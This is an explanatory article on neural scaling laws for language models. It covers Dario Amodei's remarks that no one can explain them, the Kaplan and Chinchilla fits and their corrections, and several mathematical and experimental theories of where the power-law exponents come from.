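# Amodei's claim that scaling laws work though nobody can explain why

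## What Amodei said and what scaling laws measure

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate an AI model's error to its size, the amount of data it learned from and the computing power used to train it. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase all three, a pattern that has held over many orders of magnitude. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote the 2020 paper that set out these laws for language models. He has said more than once that nobody has a satisfying explanation for them.

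Amodei put it most plainly in August 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel asked him why scaling works, and why applying a large amount of computing to a wide enough range of data should produce something intelligent. Amodei replied that "we still don't know" and that it is "almost entirely an empirical fact". He qualified this in the rest of his answer, because part of the matter did make sense to him.

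Amodei found part of the scaling pattern intuitive by analogy with physics, where many phenomena have a few large effects and a long tail of small ones. Language looks similar. Some patterns, such as the order of nouns and verbs, turn up everywhere, and a model learns them early. Other correlations are rarer and subtler, and each tenfold increase in scale captures more of them, so it "kind of makes sense" that larger models do better. He cautioned that this explanation was hand-waving.

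A long tail gives a reason to expect improvement, but not a reason to expect it to be smooth. Amodei could not explain why loss (the error that the laws describe) falls so smoothly as the number of parameters grows, or why it does the same as the amount of data grows. He also compared the parameters to a bucket and the data to water, which suggests that the two should grow in proportion but doesn't explain the smooth curve. He mentioned that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had worked on an explanation based on the dimension of the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which the theory assumes that real data lie. Amodei considered this one idea among several and was not sure of any of them.

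### Loss, compute and power laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Loss measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3.

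Researchers write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. As a rule of thumb, C is about 6ND, because training takes roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, every doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 0.966. A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The exponent sets how steeply the line falls, and the coefficient moves the whole line up or down. Amodei was referring to a change in the coefficient when, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described better algorithms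 as "shifting the curve", so that each year a given level of performance costs about a quarter of what it did the year before.

A straight line of this kind can't go on forever, because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "my sister's name is", for example, even a perfect reader can only guess. The loss that remains for such a reader is called the irreducible loss, and any loss a model has beyond that is its reducible loss.

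### The measurements of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, the network design that language models still use, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team was mostly at OpenAI, and Amodei guided the project. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss followed a power law in each of three factors, as long as the other two were plentiful. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude.

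The network's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The team also tried other curves, such as logarithms, but they fit visibly worse. The team saw no deep meaning in the coefficients, which depend on how text is split into tokens.

When Amodei told Patel in 2023 that scaling was an empirical fact, he was repeating a caveat from a paper he had co-written, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020). The paper says that "at present we do not have a solid theoretical understanding" of any of its laws, and it calls the scaling with model size and compute "especially mysterious". Amodei and his coauthors added that without a theory it is hard to tell when one can trust the laws. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without following its molecules, and hoped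 that someone would find the underlying theory, the equivalent of "statistical mechanics" for gases.

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their laws had to fail. The compute law and the data law contradict each other when extended to about 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss near 1.7. In 2020 that looked many orders of magnitude away. Within about two years DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had redone the measurements and was training models with more than half that much compute.

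The new study came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which researchers usually call the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained network of limited size predicts less accurately than the ideal predictor. B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B are coefficients, and a and b are exponents. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

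The additive form has some theoretical basis, since one can always split a model's error into an unavoidable part, a part due to limited size and a part due to limited training. The exponents came from the data. Existing theory suggested an exponent of one half for the size term in two-layer networks, and one half as the best possible exponent for the data term. Both measured exponents were well below one half.

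The two papers disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's 2020 fits called for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every measure, scoring 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, for instance. Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team using one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Kaplan's models were also much smaller, and the line bends slightly, so a fit to the smallest models gives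 a different forecast from a fit to the largest. Hoffmann's team left that bend out of its formula.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the 2022 values by refitting the formula to 240 of the data points, recovered from their positions and colours on a published graph. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding in the published values added to the error. The old values implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla itself. The new values imply about 20. The form of the law did not change, but the original fit had put the data exponent more than a fifth too low.

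### What it costs to halve the loss

For Chinchilla's own size and data, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. The original fit gives nearly the same total, 1.92, but 0.23 of it is reducible. Nobody observes the floor directly, so any estimate of how much further the loss can fall depends on a fit.

The law for compute applies when each compute budget is split between parameters and data to minimize loss. Both penalties then shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the exponent for compute is ab/(a + b). This is about 0.155 with the original values and 0.18 with the corrected ones. With an exponent of 1/6, which is between these two values, halving the reducible loss takes 2^6, or 64, times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.05, it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

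| Fit | Irreducible loss | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none in the formula | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 |

Kaplan's team fitted their power laws without an irreducible term, so their exponents describe the total loss, while the later ones describe only the part above the irreducible floor. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that scaling takes thousands of times less compute than people had thought. The two kinds of exponent can even agree. At a budget where reducible loss makes up 28 percent of the total, a reducible exponent of 0.18 means the total falls with an exponent of 0.05. The corrected formula puts that budget at around 10^20 operations, which is within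 the range of the 2020 experiments, though the match can only be rough because the text and the tokens differed.

The distinction between reducible and total loss matters more as models grow. Using 64 times Chinchilla's compute would halve its reducible loss but lower its total loss only from 1.97 to about 1.9. No amount of compute would halve the total, because more than half of it is irreducible.

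### The other claims in the interview

Amodei told Patel that he could not explain the curve but that it was "super predictable", sometimes to several significant figures, which he would not expect outside physics. "Several" is generous for the data published in 2020. Kaplan's team found that identical runs with different random starting points varied by about 0.02. On a loss between 2 and 3, that makes the first two figures reliable and the third uncertain, which is still remarkable precision for such a messy field.

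Amodei said that he could not have forecast when models would learn capabilities such as arithmetic or programming, and that the change was sometimes abrupt. He compared this to weather, where the averages are predictable but a particular day is not. He added that a model's chance of answering a sum correctly may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before anyone sees it get one right. Something continuous may therefore be going on beneath the abrupt change, though he said he did not understand what it was.

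When asked whether anything would fail to emerge with scale, Amodei named alignment and values. He said that predicting text teaches a model about the world, but "its job is facts not values". The task does not determine what the model should do or care about, so he saw no guarantee that a larger model would have good values, and he did not expect them to emerge this way.

He thought it very unlikely that the laws would simply stop. Developers could run out of data or compute, though he would have bet against both. The architecture could also be wrong. He expected a different slope with LSTMs, an older kind of network. Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs matched transformers early in a passage but fell behind on later tokens. If progress stopped for none of these reasons, he would suspect the next-word objective. Skilled programming may depend on a few rare tokens, and their signal could be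 lost because the loss is an average over all tokens. In that case he would turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for reaching a goal. Still, he granted that "we could hit a wall tomorrow".

### Whether his account has changed

Patel asked the question again in February 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, and Amodei answered differently. He said he still believed the hypothesis he had set out in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that clever methods matter little compared with seven things: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. He reported that the pretraining laws had continued to hold and that reinforcement learning now showed the same pattern, with scores on mathematics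 contests rising in step with the logarithm of training time.

The seven items are conditions for scaling to work. They don't explain why the resulting curve should be a power law, so someone who accepted all of them could still ask the question Amodei raised in 2023.

Amodei came closer to a mechanism in November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dario Amodei*. He again said that scaling had some "magic" to it that no theory yet explained, and that only induction from past years supported the expectation that it would continue. But he also extended the long-tail idea he had discussed with Patel. He noted that electrical noise in a resistor mixes fluctuations of many sizes, whose strength falls off smoothly in proportion to one over the frequency. Patterns in language might be distributed in a similar way, from common words through grammar and sentence structure to the themes of whole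 paragraphs. If the tail of these patterns is smooth, a network that captures more of it as it grows will also improve smoothly. This addresses the gap he had left open in 2023, but it leaves the smoothness of the tail to be explained. Amodei suggested that it might come from the long evolution of language, a guess he called "pure speculation".

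## Mathematical explanations based on the structure of data

Amodei's long-tail idea is informal, but several groups of researchers have developed similar ideas mathematically. They assume something about the data, such as that it has few dimensions or that its patterns form a long tail, and calculate how fast the reducible loss must fall as a model or its dataset grows.

### The data manifold

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Nearly all such lists look like static, so real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible lists. The data-manifold theory treats this part as a surface on which a much smaller number of coordinates, d, locates any photograph, and it treats text the same way.

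Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network uses its parameters to divide this surface into cells and makes a simple fit in each one. With N parameters there are about N cells. If the surface is a line, each cell has a width of 1/N. If it is a square, the width is 1/N^(1/2), because the cells have to cover two directions, and in d dimensions it is N^(−1/d). Within a cell, the network approximates the true function by a straight slope. That misses the function's curvature, and the resulting error grows as the square of the cell's width. Squared-error loss squares it again, which gives the fourth power of the width:

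L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

Cross-entropy has the same exponent because, when the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, the excess loss is proportional to the square of their error.

In d dimensions, halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters. With 12 dimensions, a network needs 4,096 times as many parameters to cut its reducible loss by a factor of 16. This would explain why the straight line extends so far, because a network has to grow by orders of magnitude before its resolution changes much. It would also explain why different architectures have similar exponents, since they learn from the same data.

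Dividing 4 by a measured exponent gives the dimension. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies about 53 dimensions, and an exponent of 1/3, close to the Chinchilla fits, implies 12. The lower figure is fairer because the theory describes only the reducible loss, while Kaplan's exponent describes the total loss.

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the formula on artificial data generated by random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to copy the teachers. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in a student's last hidden layer, and the estimates were close to 4 divided by the exponent. One teacher added a function of three inputs to a separate function of six. The exponent for this teacher depended only on the six-input function, as the theory predicts for a network that can learn the two functions separately.

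The theory fit text less well. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension d of 90 or more in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts only that loss falls at least as fast as N^(−4/d), but they conceded that the result was "quite far from equality". Their method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens they found a dimension of only about 7, so text may not have a single dimension.

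Later work has not settled the number of dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports between 5 and 38, whatever the model's size. The upper end of that range is compatible with an exponent of 1/3 but not with 0.076, which requires at least 53 dimensions. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the 4 in the formula with a 2 and gets 5.7 dimensions from the Chinchilla exponent. Because predictions range from 6 to 53 and measurements from 5 to over 90, text currently provides little evidence for or against the theory.

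### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

Some scaling can be explained without any assumption about the shape of the data. Suppose a developer trains a small model of fixed size on more and more examples. Its loss approaches the best that a model of that size can do, and the remaining gap comes from which examples happened to be in the dataset. The gap shrinks as 1/D, where D is the number of examples, for much the same reason that a larger opinion poll is more accurate. Similarly, when a network gets wider and the dataset stays fixed, the gap between its loss and the limit is proportional to 1/width. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan, Lee and Sharma, 2021) calls this variance-limited scaling and reports exponents very close to 1 across several kinds of network and several datasets.

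In resolution-limited scaling, the resource being increased is the bottleneck, and the exponent depends on the data. The cell argument describes this kind of scaling, and the power laws that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams measured are examples of it. Resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling can occur in the same model. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that the bottleneck resource always has the resolution-limited exponent, while the others have variance-limited ones.

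Exponents well below 1 are therefore the ones that need explaining. Bahri and colleagues again found a good match to 4/d on artificial data, but on standard image collections they described the relationship as "less clear". Two of their other experiments suggest that the exponent for data depends more on the inputs than on the task the network has to perform. It stayed the same when they merged the 100 categories of an image collection into broader ones, but changed a lot when they added noise to the images.

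### Skills learned one at a time

Treating data as a smooth surface does not obviously explain the sudden capabilities that Amodei could not forecast. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from those capabilities in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that predicting text requires many separate facts and skills, which they called quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. They also supposed that models learn the most used quanta first, and that the k-th most used quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number.

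A model that has learned the first n quanta still incurs extra loss whenever a prediction requires one it hasn't learned. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to the sum of k^−(1+a) over every k beyond n, which is proportional to n^(−a). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, so the reducible loss follows a scaling law in N with exponent a.

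The exponent for data is different because a model needs more text to learn rarer quanta. Suppose a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum. In D tokens, the k-th quantum appears about D × k^−(1+a) times, up to a constant, so the rarest quantum with enough examples has a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). Substituting that rank for n in n^(−a) gives a data exponent of a/(1 + a).

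With a = 0.5, the exponents are 1/2 for parameters and 1/3 for data. A model with four times as many parameters can hold four times as many quanta, which halves the reducible loss. Getting the same increase in quanta from more data takes eight times as much text.

In this theory, each gain is abrupt, but the average loss falls smoothly because no single quantum contributes much to it. Learning the k-th quantum removes about a/k of the remaining reducible loss. With a = 0.5, the tenth quantum removes about 5 percent and the thousandth about 0.05 percent. A capability that depends on one quantum, or on a few of similar rank, appears suddenly, while the loss averages over thousands of quanta. Of the proposed explanations, this one most directly addresses what puzzled Amodei, that the loss falls smoothly while individual capabilities appear abruptly.

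Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on a task built to satisfy their assumptions. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks, and the answer was whether the sum of that subtask's three bits was odd or even. They set the frequencies of the subtasks with a = 0.4. As they gave small networks more units or more examples, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different points for different subtasks. The average loss followed the predicted power laws, with exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data, though the curve for parameters was noisier.

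The results on real text were harder to interpret. Michaud's team compared models of different sizes from Pythia, a family of open language models. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The team suggested that predicting a token of the second kind uses many quanta at once. They also admitted that a smooth process with no discrete pieces might be the simpler explanation.

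They then looked for the quanta inside the smallest Pythia model. For each of 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, they computed the gradient, which determines how training would adjust the parameters. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that they use the same part of the network. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. On logarithmic axes, the sizes of the groups fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the models' scaling exponent.

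The team estimated the uncertainty in that slope to be at least 0.2, so a could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents for parameters. The search found interesting groups, but it was a weak test of the theory because a wide range of slopes would have been consistent with it.

The quantization theory also predicts that the exponent for data is always smaller than the one for parameters, which allows a sharper test. In the original Chinchilla fit, the parameter exponent of 0.339 implies 0.253 for data, fairly close to the 0.285 that Hoffmann's team found. In the corrected fit, 0.348 implies 0.258, but the measured value is 0.366, larger than the parameter exponent. Kaplan's data exponent is also the larger one. One possible reason is that the theory treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta learned, whereas in practice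 larger networks also learn more from each example. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) relaxes another assumption by letting networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. Its model includes the quantization and manifold theories as special cases.

### Long tails in the data

A power law can arise even when the learner is far simpler than a neural network. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed one that only memorizes. Each example has a single feature, such as a word, that fixes the right answer. The learner answers correctly if it has met the feature before and fails if it hasn't. If f_k is the frequency of feature k, the expected error after n examples is the sum over all features of

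f_k × (1 − f_k)^n

which is the chance that feature k comes next, multiplied by the chance that it has not appeared so far.

How quickly the error falls depends on the frequencies of the features. If there are m equally common features, the error after n examples shrinks exponentially, as e^(−n/m). If the frequency of the kth most common feature falls as k^−(1+a), the error falls as n^(−a/(1+a)), with the same exponent that Michaud's team later derived for data. After n examples the learner has met most features with frequencies above 1/n and few of the rarer ones, so its error is roughly the combined frequency of the features rarer than 1/n. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) extends the analysis to data with layers of hidden rules, where the curve is S-shaped if the rules are equally common.

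Hutter also explained that textbook statistics doesn't account for the scaling laws seen in language, because models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically have exponents of 1/2 or 1, which are too high. He conjectured that any explanation needs data of unlimited complexity, in which there is always something rarer left to learn.

Data can have long tails other than word frequencies. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, examined the spectrum of a dataset, which lists how much the data vary along each independent direction, from most to least. In both small photographs and Wikipedia articles, the variation along the i-th direction fell roughly as i^−(1+a) over a few orders of magnitude. The spectrum had no gap separating information from noise, and including one more direction always helped a little.

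They then solved a model with such data exactly. It passes each input through many random nonlinear functions, called random features, and fits a linear regression to the results. The loss falls as a power law with exponent a in the number of features or examples, whichever is smaller. They summed this up as "power-law in, power-law out". Random data without structure gave no scaling law. In the model, it is best to increase features and examples in equal proportion, as Hoffmann's team had found for parameters and tokens.

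The solution also shows that scaling would stop if the data came from a finite number of underlying directions. The loss would flatten once the features or the examples outnumbered those directions. In 2022 nobody had seen this in a language model. The power law that Maloney and colleagues found in Wikipedia text may partly come from GPT-2 rather than the text, because they converted the text into numbers with GPT-2's embedding, a code for tokens that the network had already learned.

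*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model of text that predicts the next word from the current word alone. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table of word pairs would have 2.5 billion entries. To limit the model's capacity, Enoch and Dohmatob give each word a fixed list of random numbers and let the model learn only how to use those lists. The length of the lists, called the width, measures that capacity.

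They assumed that the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and calculated how much worse the limited model does than the full table. Given enough text, this excess error falls as width^−a. The curves from their formulas closely matched those of models trained on WikiText-2 (2 million tokens) and OpenWebText2 (2.1 billion tokens).

But the power law holds only when 1 + a is greater than 1, and its measured values in the two collections were 0.935 and 0.944. Below 1, the theorem predicts that the excess error barely falls until the width is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary. Enoch and Dohmatob therefore predicted the behaviour of a small model on real text very well, but in a range where it doesn't follow the kind of law they set out to explain. This needn't count against the quantization theory, because the frequencies of facts and skills may fall off differently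 from those of single words. But it does mean that the long tail of word frequencies, which is the easiest to measure, can't simply be used in place of the others.

### Whether the question has only moved

All these theories derive a power law by assuming some regularity in the data. They leave open why skills should have power-law frequencies, or why text should have a dozen dimensions. The same question applies to word frequencies. Zipf's law, the rule that the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, is over a century old. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives neural scaling from a version of it in a chain of theorems, but notes that Zipf's law itself has no single explanation. Proposed causes range from random typing to a tendency for words already in use to be used again.

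An explanation can still be progress if it replaces one question with another. Statistical mechanics explains the gas laws without explaining why there are molecules. It was convincing because physicists could study molecules separately, and researchers can likewise measure the structure of text without training a series of models. If the exponent calculated from that measurement matches the observed one, the theory has made a correct prediction.

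Dębowski made this kind of comparison using earlier researchers' estimate of how the information in a text grows with its length, which they had obtained with a compression program. The estimate implies exponents of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters, and he found that these were much higher than Kaplan's 0.095 and 0.076. But his formulas describe the reducible loss, so the corrected Chinchilla values of 0.37 and 0.35 are a better comparison. Against those values, the predictions are too low by nearly half for data and more than a quarter for parameters. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) takes the same approach with two other measured properties of text.

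The other weakness is that these models are unlike transformers. Hutter's learner can't generalize, and the random-features models never learn features. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how such theories apply to large language models. Maloney's team was more hopeful, arguing that if a model with random features reproduces the scaling laws, learning features is probably not essential to them. But a memorizing table, a regression and a list of skills all produce a power law, so finding one in a language model does little to show which mechanism produces it.

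In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the field as a whole. But they write "We still do not know" about why loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent, almost the same words Amodei used in 2023. They add that no framework can reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, though recent work has made a start. Michaud, who proposed the quantization theory three years earlier, is a co-author.

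## Experiments on where the power law comes from

In 2025 and 2026, several groups looked for evidence beyond the scaling curve by measuring the text before training, replacing it with artificial data, or looking inside the trained networks. Their conclusions partly conflict on whether the exponents come from the text or from the network.

### Predicting the exponent from text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, a February 2026 paper by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, predicts the data exponent from two measurements of text. Its central idea is that more training data lets a model use words further back in the text.

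One measurement is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as a predictor sees more of the preceding text. Cagnetta's team assumed that H_n, the lowest loss any predictor could reach from the previous n tokens, approaches its floor as n^(−γ). The other is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. They assumed that this correlation falls as n^(−β).

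A model has to learn these correlations from a limited sample. In D tokens of text, chance produces apparent correlations of a size proportional to D^(−1/2), so a model can detect a real correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than that. The greatest distance at which it can do so, n*, grows with the amount of data:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within this range. Its loss is then close to the best possible with n* tokens of context, which gives

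L − E ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The values of γ and β fully determine this exponent. In TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by two OpenAI models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. Doubling the useful context therefore takes about 3.4 times as much text and cuts the reducible loss by 20 percent.

The team trained transformers on larger and larger portions of TinyStories and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared the models' loss with these predictions. The measured ranges below come from the first five points of each curve.

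| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.177 to 0.195 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.132 to 0.155 |

With twelve points, the measured range for TinyStories drops to 0.149–0.175, which barely overlaps the prediction. The team expected the formula to fail once the useful context approached the longest passage the model could read.

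A separate check is less likely to succeed by chance. The theory predicts how much data a model needs before it can use the token n places back, and therefore how the loss at each context length should depend on D. When Cagnetta and colleagues used γ and β to rescale the loss curves for each context length, nearly all fell onto a single curve. For one type of network trained on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65 instead of 0.88, though the network's overall exponent still agreed with the prediction.

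The theory covers only scaling with data, and the team tested it on a small scale. The useful context in the experiments reached a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can read passages of 100,000 tokens or more and train on trillions. Measuring γ also requires a trained network, because there are too many possible contexts to count. Different architectures gave similar values, but the central estimate for WikiText comes from only three points.

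### Power laws from data without any

Most theories that trace scaling to the data assume the data already contain a power law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether this assumption is necessary. They generated a network of 8,192 nodes with about 53,000 random links, so each node had around 13 neighbours. A program walked from node to node, choosing a neighbour at random each time, and the list of visited nodes served as the text. All nodes are about equally common in such a text, and correlations fade exponentially with distance.

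The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still followed a power law. The average exponent was 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curves had mean squared errors nearly 7 times as large as those of the power laws for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

This shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't, but the scaling with dataset size has a simple explanation. A program could solve the task by counting how often each node follows each other node, and its excess loss would shrink as 1/D, as in variance-limited scaling. Barkeshli's team derived this baseline, and the transformers did slightly worse than it, with an exponent of 0.75 instead of 1. The data exponents of language are much lower, and a finite table of transition probabilities may do little to explain them.

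Counting does not explain the parameter exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues suggested that training finds good solutions more easily as a network grows, or that power laws develop inside the network even when the data have none.

They also made the data gradually more like language. They trained two-layer transformers first on sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of token pairs in web text, then on text generated by one-layer and two-layer language models, and finally on the web text itself.

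| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random walk, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Token pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Most of the fall in the parameter exponent occurs when the text first has structure beyond pairs of neighbouring tokens. The data exponent changes less from token pairs to real text. So although the experiment began as evidence against a data-based explanation, it also shows that the data affect the exponents, at least in small networks.

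### Exponents set by the network

Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT argue that the network and how it is trained determine the scaling exponents of large language models, while the training text affects only the coefficients. They propose separate mechanisms for training time, width and depth.

The mechanism for training time involves softmax, which turns a network's scores for each token into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. To give one token a probability near 1, the network must raise that token's score far above the others, but the gradient that raises it weakens as the prediction improves. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, calculated how fast learning slows down as a result.

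Suppose that a network already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to spread their scores further apart. Let b be the typical spread. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, explain the next step in terms of near ties. Most contexts have a clear winner and add almost nothing to the loss, so the remaining loss comes from those in which the top two scores are still close. The share of such contexts is proportional to 1/b, and so is the loss. Training increases b at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/b²:

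db/dt ∝ 1/b², so b ∝ t^(1/3)

The part of the loss that further training can remove is therefore proportional to t^(−1/3), where t is the number of training steps, weighted by the size of the adjustments at each step. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as long. Developers usually show a model each token only once, so t is roughly proportional to D and the data exponent should also be about 1/3.

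The argument holds only if the target probabilities are sharply peaked and the network is still far from matching them. In the group's one-layer toy network, the loss fell roughly exponentially when the target probabilities were flat, and as a power law with an exponent of 1/3 when they were peaked.

Pythia's developers published copies of their models from many stages of training, which allows a direct test. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted the exponent for training time in four of these models and found values from 0.31 to 0.37. The loss curves for different model sizes also coincided once Liu and Gore subtracted the loss each model was approaching.

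The inside of the network matched the theory less well. Under the theory, the output scores should keep spreading apart, but in Pythia they stopped while the loss was still falling. In the original paper, Liu and colleagues attributed this to parameters changing direction instead of growing, a case their solvable model did not cover.

The attention study, from September 2026, found a better candidate in the separate softmax inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. In the largest Pythia model, the scores in some attention heads grew at roughly t^(1/3) late in training, while the output scores did not. Liu and colleagues then trained a small Pythia model to copy another model's output scores directly, which bypasses the final softmax. The late part of the loss curve still had an exponent near 1/3, and some attention scores kept growing, so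 the output layer can't be the only cause. Both versions of the theory predict 1/3, so the match with Pythia's loss curves could not distinguish between them.

Width affects a language model's errors through superposition. The model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the width of the network. Its vocabulary may have over 50,000 tokens, while m is at most a few thousand, so the tokens cannot all have perpendicular directions in m-dimensional space. The network gives them partly overlapping directions instead, and the overlaps cause errors.

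In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a toy network to study where the power law comes from. The network is trained to compress up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then reconstruct them. The researchers chose how often each feature appears in the data. They could make the network represent only the most common features or nearly all of them by adjusting a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights.

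When the network represented only the common features, its loss was the combined frequency of the features it left out, as in the quantization theory. The loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. When the network represented nearly all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line.

The reason is that the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference. The exponent rose above 1 only when a few features were far more common than the rest, and token frequencies in text are not that uneven.

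Liu and colleagues studied four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the squared overlaps between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred an exponent of 0.88 for Chinchilla. But wider models usually have more layers too, so neither exponent measures the effect of width alone.

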